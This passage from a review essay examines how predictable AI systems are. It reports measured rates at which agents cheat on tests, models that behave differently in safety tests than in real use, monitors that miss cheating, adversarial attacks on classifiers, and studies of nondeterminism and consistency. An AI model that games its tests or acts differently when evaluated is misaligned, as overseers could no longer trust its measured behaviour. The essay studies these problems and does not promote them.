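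OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 80 times the lowest rate. No one could have predicted which runs would involve cheating, but a company choosing an agent can learn a lot from a difference that large.

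Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. By the simple formula, about 140 independent runs would produce an interval that wide, and 10,000 would have narrowed it to roughly 3.7% to 4.5%. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and repeats add less information than new scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% lies just below the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, but it also has a margin of error. Since both models faced the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would better show whether they really differ.

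Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### What a rate depends on

A model's measured rate is specific to the inputs, setup and grader used to measure it. Changing any of these can move the rate by far more than its margin of error.

Changing the prompt alone can change how often a model cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the basic prompt and 8.5% with a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure. However, four of the models cheated more after being told not to.

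These results also show how cheating can distort a measure of ability. With the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Even a precise estimate of the pass rate would have overstated the models' ability.

Published cheating rates may have different denominators. Kouremetis mentions one earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of all the logs it examined and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. He found it in 37.1% of successful runs with the basic prompt. A model that rarely succeeds could cheat in most of its successes and still have a low rate over all its runs.

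A measured rate also depends on how many cases the grader catches. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and calls the results lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, the highest rate of the five models. The simple formula gives an interval from 11.0% to 17.2%. If the monitor had missed a fifth of the cases, the true rate would have been 17.6%, which is outside that interval. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST, the US standards institute, reports in its own audit, but NIST still describes the figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

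The hardest condition to meet is that test inputs resemble the inputs a model receives in use. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios are not a random sample of the work companies give agents, so Claude Opus 5.5's interval isn't a forecast for any one company. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Developers can try to avoid such gaps by estimating rates from real traffic.

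Zhou and colleagues would measure a separate rate for each condition, so that a user can look up the one that applies. This is better than a single average, but it needs far more data. If a tester spreads 10,000 runs evenly over 100 combinations of task, language and tools, each combination gets 100 runs, and a rate of 30% has a margin of error of nine points either way. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not show up in most of those combinations. The tester also has to choose the combinations in advance, and people may use the system in ways that fit none of them.

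## The view that classifiers were never as predictable as the contrast suggests

A third view is that classifiers were never easy to predict either, so generative models differ from them only in degree. No single author makes this whole case, which draws on separate lines of research into classifiers. Most of the researchers weren't comparing classifiers with generative models, and some would reject the conclusion. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) describe a decade of slow progress in defending classifiers against attack, but they argue that large language models are even harder to secure.

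The classical test covers only inputs from the same source as the test set, so a classifier can pass it and still fail badly in use.

### Tiny changes that flip a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs by turning training around. They fixed the weights and adjusted the picture, looking for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give picture x a chosen wrong label l. Their program minimised

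c × |r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability, and c controls how heavily the program penalises large changes.

Researchers made every network they studied misclassify every picture they tried by changing the pictures slightly. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a series of different pictures "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. A small network that misclassified 1.5% of unaltered handwritten digits in testing got every altered digit wrong. The changes to the digits averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise some 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% of the classifications were still correct.

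Szegedy and colleagues suggested that ordinary tests miss these inputs because adversarial examples may be extremely rare among natural pictures and yet lie very close to almost every one of them. A random sample would then almost never include one, but a deliberate search would find one quickly. The 1.5% error rate was correct for digits that turn up by chance, but it did not predict how often the classifier would fail on digits that an attacker had chosen. Similarly, a chatbot's failure rate on ordinary prompts does not predict how often it will fail when people try to get past its safeguards.

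An attacker may not need the exact classifier. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the same collection of digits, then tested the second on images altered to fool the first. The second network's error rate rose only from 2.1% to 5.9%. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, it rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that strength. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it isn't limited to deep networks.

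According to Rando and colleagues, even the "toy" version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, remains largely unsolved. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that scores on standard robustness benchmarks have risen steadily, but that new defences often collapse under stronger attacks.

### New pictures from the same source

A classifier can also perform worse than its test score suggests, even when nobody is attacking it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process used to create the test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They collected pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested image classifiers from a decade of research on 10,000 of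 the new pictures.

The best classifier's accuracy fell from 83% on the old test pictures to 72% on the new ones, and others lost as much as 14 points. The margin of error was only about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. Gradual tuning to the old pictures doesn't seem to explain it either, because the later classifiers, whose developers had had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost slightly less than the earlier ones.

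The losses were also very regular. To a good approximation,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Scores on the old pictures overstated how often a classifier would be right on the new ones, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. A classifier that scored 75% on the old pictures would score about 63% on the new ones. Anyone who had tested a few classifiers on the new pictures could have forecast the other classifiers' scores quite well.

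Recht and colleagues traced much of the difference to how they chose the pictures. At least ten workers judged whether each picture showed its category, and the share who said yes was the picture's selection frequency. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test when the researchers used only the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, and 11.8 points lower when they tried to match the selection frequencies of the original pictures, although the labels were correct in both sets.

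In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a flaw in the matching. Because each picture had so few votes, some got a high selection frequency by luck, and the new set was therefore harder than it appeared from those frequencies. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this bias, they could account for all but 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop.

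The correction weakens the most alarming reading, that classifiers fail on pictures just like those they handled correctly in testing. The new pictures lowered accuracy mostly because they were harder. But this doesn't help a developer much, because a team of specialists trying to copy a well-documented test made a noticeably harder one without realising it, and a company that deploys a classifier has far less control over the pictures its customers send.

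### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers can have the same test score and behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Developers can't distinguish these models by their test scores, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

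They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose this rate is 0.1 a day. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 both match the early data perfectly, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

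The same thing happens in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, with the same data and settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one.

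However, the average score on pixelated pictures was only 19.7%, so pixelation mattered far more than the seed. On brighter pictures and on photographs of objects in unusual settings, the copies' scores varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points. But copies with similar scores can still label many pictures differently. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, any two copies disagreed 16% of the time.

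In a medical example closer to real use, the researchers trained ten copies of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but one was clearly more trustworthy than the other for the new type. A hospital with the new type would have to test its copy on its own camera to learn how far to trust the probabilities, because the developer's test wouldn't show this.

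Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50. The models in each group differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between models in the same group, except for two models in one group. Yet models in the same group disagreed on some images, from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

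The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because an image counts as affected if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the others. As a rule of thumb, two models from the same training process disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Larger networks disagreed less when the extra size made them more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and sending a doctor the cases where they disagree, although this misses cases that all the models get wrong in the same way.

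Chance affects every reply a chatbot gives, whereas it affects a classifier only during training. That makes a classifier easier to check, but its consistency doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depended on the random seed used in training.

### Predicting what people will do

Some classifiers predict events that haven't happened yet. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to help decide how to treat people by predicting their futures. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and studied eight in detail, including systems for bail, hiring, loans and child protection. They raised seven objections to such systems and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases.

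One objection is that a classifier can perform much worse in use than its developer's figures suggest. In 2017 the healthcare software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool. When Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021, they measured an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version.

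More data doesn't always prevent this. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data, so courts there detain too many people.

Training data can also mislead because it reflects what people were already doing. One hospital algorithm learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of being readmitted, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The pattern was real and would have held up in a classical test, but a hospital that gave those patients less care because of it would have endangered them.

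Another objection is that social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had 137 facts about each defendant, but Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula with two facts did nearly as well. This is weaker evidence that classifiers are unpredictable, because a system can be bad at predicting people while its own error rate is stable and well known. The sepsis tool is better evidence because its performance surprised its users.

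### Classifiers that change, and change the world

The classical test assumes a fixed classifier, but companies have long retrained spam filters, advertising systems and recommendation systems while they were in use. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes static training, where a developer trains a model once and uses it for a while, from dynamic training, where the developer retrains it continuously or often and usually runs the latest version.

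A static model is easier to check before release, but it goes out of date. Google gives the example of a model trained only on sales from July and August to predict who will buy flowers. It works well for months and then fails around Valentine's Day. Dynamic training can keep up with such changes, but the developer has to build, test and release a new product repeatedly. Engineers also need to watch for corrupted data and be able to go back to an earlier version.

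Spam filters need updating partly because spammers adapt to them. *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (2026) traces research on attacks against classifiers to the early 2000s, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and a sender who rewrites messages to get past it. Each retraining also brings back the problem of underspecification, because the new version may behave differently on unusual inputs even if it gets the same score. Language-model systems that learn after release raise similar questions, although some can change without retraining.

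A classifier can also affect what it predicts, even if nobody is trying to fool it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of this effect, called "performative prediction", in 2020. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gives the example of a video service that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves less accurate, because drivers move to a road that is forecast to be clear.

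Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a long delay, and the actual delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 minutes attracts drivers and leads to a delay of 25. A forecast of 20 leads to a delay of 20, so it comes true even though it has changed people's behaviour. If the app starts at 10 and then always forecasts the previous delay, its forecasts go from 10 to 25, 17.5 and 21.25, and approach 20.

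Now suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 20 minutes would still come true. But if an app starts with a forecast of 18 and changes it each time to match the delay that resulted, its next forecasts are 23, 15.5 and 26.75, each further off than the one before.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces would leave it unchanged. Under their assumptions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if

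ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data affects the next round of training, and γ how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most the factor on the left. In the traffic example, the corresponding factor is 0.5 when drivers react weakly and 1.5 when they react strongly.

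The theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without such conditions there may be no single stable model, or finding one may be computationally infeasible. It also proves that some methods of continual retraining can still achieve stability, no matter how people respond to the predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise argues that a system can shape social outcomes and still predict them rigorously.

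Even so, a stable model may be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. They also point out that a platform can reduce its errors either by learning what people like or by steering people towards things that are easier to predict. Tests on data collected before release can't detect this steering. A recommendation system, like a chatbot, may influence the same person every day for years.

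### Does a fixed list of labels limit the harm?

Generative models may still be less predictable than classifiers, despite the evidence that classifiers are unpredictable too. They produce open-ended output, and they also share classifiers' weaknesses: people can attack them, their inputs change, and their training depends on chance.

A classifier's mistake is always one of the labels on its list. With k labels, there are k × (k − 1) ways to confuse one label with another, so an X-ray program that answers "healthy" or "diseased" can make only two kinds of mistake. A hospital can work out in advance what would follow from a missed disease or a false alarm, and decide how much of each it will accept. This works even if the error rate is higher than expected, because the kinds of error stay the same. Nobody can list every mistake that an agent with access to a company's files might make. In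 Gray Swan's test, an agent deleted a file that another team was using. To check for that mistake beforehand, a tester would have had to think of it.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded on a chatbot than on an image classifier. A program can check whether a small change to a picture made the classifier produce a wrong label. An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the reply is harmful, which has no formal definition. They add that non-experts have trouble judging whether a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb would work.

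Defenders of the third view can answer that a label does no harm by itself, and its consequences depend on what people do with it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues list the decisions that follow from predictions in their eight cases. A high risk score may lead a court to keep someone in jail, a county to investigate a family, or a college to offer a student extra help. Some of these decisions also affect the outcome being predicted. For example, setting higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.

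Their starkest example is a system that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly accused 30,000 parents, leaving families with debts of up to hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge them. The prime minister and the whole cabinet eventually resigned. Anyone could have foreseen that the system might wrongly accuse people of fraud, but that would not have told them how much damage the accusations would do.

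This answer shows that a short list of labels doesn't guarantee a short list of consequences. But classifiers and agents still differ, because people decided what the Dutch system's label would trigger. They could have required an official to check every accusation, or suspended repayments during an appeal, without changing the classifier. An agent chooses many of its actions itself, so its developer has to limit what it can do. An agent's possible mistakes are nearly as easy to list as a classifier's if it can only approve or refuse refunds of up to $50, but not if it can also send emails and edit the customer database.

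## How much do outputs vary when the task stays the same?

A chatbot or agent can give different results on the same task because the software draws tokens at random, the computer's rounding errors change from one run to the next, and people word the same request in different ways.

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to control. The software's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so a tester who reuses the seed gets the same draws. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draws altogether. But according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, neither step removes the variation caused by rounding, which needs a separate remedy.

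### Different texts at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different texts even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the differences to how many other people are using the model at the time.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 and rounds 1,238 up to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random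 orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests in batches, so more users mean larger batches. Its chips have many cores that work in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and combines the results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the score of each token. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

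A server that receives exactly the same batch of requests twice will produce the same results both times. The variation looks random to users because they can't see or control the other requests in the batch. Horace He found that none of the variation comes from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blame.

He tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". At a temperature of zero, 1,000 runs of 1,000 tokens each produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The 992 runs must have split further at later points where the top tokens were almost equally likely.

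When He substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix makes the model slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which guarantees repeatable output only for the requests that need it, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic.

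Rounding could also flip a classifier's label if its top two scores were almost equal. But a classifier compares scores once per input, while a language model does so for every token, or 1,000 times for a text of 1,000 tokens. If rounding had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token, independently of the others, about 63% of such texts would contain at least one change. Most of these changes would be as harmless as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. A change matters more when a later step depends on the exact text, such as when an agent writes a command and runs it.

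*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results can vary with batch size and also with the hardware, which users often can't choose and testers often overlook.

### The same question in other words

Changing the wording can have much larger effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the early evidence, including a study by Sclar and colleagues in which one model's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked first.

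Much of this variation may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions using 12 prompt templates. They first scored the answers with common automatic methods, which compare the probabilities of the permitted answers or look for an answer in a fixed format. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the full answers instead, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was about half a point. The models' ranking also varied much less between templates.

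People then checked a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult set of science questions, the figure was 52%, so the choice of template affected the result on nearly half the questions. Overall scores still varied little, because new errors on some questions offset new correct answers on others.

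More recent work shows that the problem remains even with better scoring. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made several kinds of change to the questions in standard benchmarks. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained all the information needed to answer them. The table gives the accuracy lost under the worst change of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

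| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt performance more than paraphrases did for all three models, although a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read. GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. All three models are older than those in Gray Swan's tracker. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

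Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in a model's results into two parts, much as Miller does, but they use different wordings of each question instead of repeated answers to it. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model answering the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. The second part would be zero if a model got the same 60% of questions right under every wording, and it would be all of the variance if the model got every question right under 60% of the wordings. For some models, the second part was as much as half of the variance. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt once and couldn't separate wording from other causes of variation.

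### Five attempts at every task

An agent works through many steps, so a small early difference has more chance to grow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

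Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to rule out sampling as a source of variation. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so sampling may have affected those results. On GAIA, the agents also used web pages that can change between runs.

The main measure is outcome consistency, which depends on p, the share of a task's five runs that succeed:

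outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. With four successes in five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36. With three successes, the score is 0.04. The score can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score 0.04 if the researchers could run each task often enough to measure p exactly.

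With only five runs, the measure makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and such tasks would score 0.2 on average.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, which produced a gap between pass@k and pass^k. The researchers combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

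The agents tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues compared how often each type of action occurred and how many changes were needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test in one run, but edits the file before reading it and running the test in another. The two runs match perfectly on the first measure because they contain the same actions. They score only one third on the second, because two of the three steps must be changed to make the sequences match. Such differences make an agent's work harder to audit even when the result is right. The computing power used also varied considerably between runs, especially on GAIA.

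The researchers tested robustness by making tools fail at random 20% of the time, changing the format of the data the tools returned, and paraphrasing the instructions. Most models handled the faults and new formats well, but paraphrases caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few valid ways to handle a request, so a slight misreading does limited damage, but the same misreading may lead an agent that can search the whole web to take a completely different approach.

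An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can warn people when it is likely to have failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. In recent models, especially Claude models, average confidence was closer to the actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help anyone find the failures. On τ-bench, newer models' ratings were generally better at separating successes from failures, though most models' ratings were still little better than chance. On GAIA, newer models' ratings were not clearly better at this, and those of some of the newest models were worse.

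Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time, which they mention when explaining why some models were more consistent on harder tasks. This could also raise the scores of weaker models, so consistency is hard to interpret without the success rate.

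The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and other benchmarks or software could give different results. Agents may need a temperature above zero to perform best, so they could be less reliable in practice than in this study. The models tested also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their formula shows how accurate an agent must be before its accuracy guarantees high consistency. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.25. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. As models improve, they will become consistent on tasks they have nearly mastered, but developers will also want to give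 them harder tasks, where they may be less consistent.

### Too much of the same

Researchers who study creative writing complain of the opposite, that models vary too little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and had each model answer every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Two unrelated answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, and identical ones would score 1.

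In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than people expect.

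Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will be similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a language and a format. Among the original study's answers, pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

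The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found rivers in 80.5% of 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, along with many less common ideas. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting what people write.

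Changing the prompt reduced repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. They found no clear increase in the number of different ideas.

Post-training is one cause of the sameness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training on human preferences made a model's summaries less varied, both when it summarised the same text repeatedly and when it summarised different texts. Jiang and colleagues found a possible reason by having 25 people rate each answer in a set. The programs that stand in for human judgement during training matched people's ratings less well when several answers were about equally good. If such a program wrongly prefers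 one of several good answers, it would teach a model to keep giving that one.

But preference training may not be the main cause of the lost variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The version that reasons before answering kept 38% of the variety in meaning that it had after pre-training, and the version that answers directly kept 34%. In the reasoning version, the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example answers, removed 62% of the original variety, and preference training removed another 4%. In the direct version, whose examples came from more sources, imitation removed 38% and preference training 23%. Models that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93%. The study covers one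 family of fairly small models, so the proportions may differ in other models.

On open-ended tasks, the trained models' outputs often contained fewer ideas but a wider range of words than before training. Models used as graders chose the trained models' stories over the original model's in over 97% of comparisons, even though the trained models' stories were more like one another.

Losing some of this variety was also an improvement, because it consisted of wrong answers. On school maths problems, the model was right in 56% of attempts after pre-training, and the finished reasoning version was right in 93%. Among tasks with checkable answers, the share of the narrowing that remained when only correct answers were compared ranged from 38% on one set of programming problems to 83% on a test of following instructions.

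Some models strongly prefer one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models told to choose between options with equal probability gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the options' scores differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 14 makes one option 1.2 million times as likely as the other, and at a temperature of 2 it is still about 1,100 times as likely. The output for such a prompt is almost as predictable as a classifier's label, even with sampling switched on.

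### Finding the borderline tasks

An agent's runs on the same task may all follow the same general plan and still end differently, because one wrong refund or missed web page is enough to turn a success into a failure. The main idea of an answer changes much less between runs than the wording or the order of the steps. Results vary most on tasks the agent can only just manage, and much less on very easy or very hard ones.

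An agent's average score can also be steady across runs, even when its results on some tasks vary. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100, always fails at 20, and has an even chance at the other ten. Its score will average 75%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points between full runs. If it had a 75% chance at every task instead, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 4.3 points. Because the first agent is uncertain on only ten tasks, a company could also assign those tasks to people.

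A tester can find many of these borderline tasks by running each task several times and with several wordings. A classifier has borderline inputs too, but repeating the test doesn't reveal them. A tester can find those by comparing separately trained copies of the classifier, as D'Amour and colleagues did.

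## How well can a model's capabilities be measured and forecast?

Running a task several times shows how reliably a finished model does it in one setup. Developers also want to know the most a model can do when someone equips it well, but the measured result depends partly on how hard the testers try. They also want to predict what their next model will be able to do, and the accuracy of those predictions depends partly on whether past trends continue.

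### Are sudden abilities an effect of scoring?

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its score on a single task jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic fits this definition. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

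In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from how testers score the answers. According to *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which disagrees with them, they claim that emergence is a "mirage" produced by nonlinear or all-or-nothing scores.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the tester counts it as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

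| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Improving accuracy per token from 50% to 80% barely raises the score, but the much smaller improvement from 90% to 99% raises it from 35% to 90%. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 such problems, a model with 50% accuracy per token has a 91% chance of getting none right and looking no better than a model that can't do the task at all.

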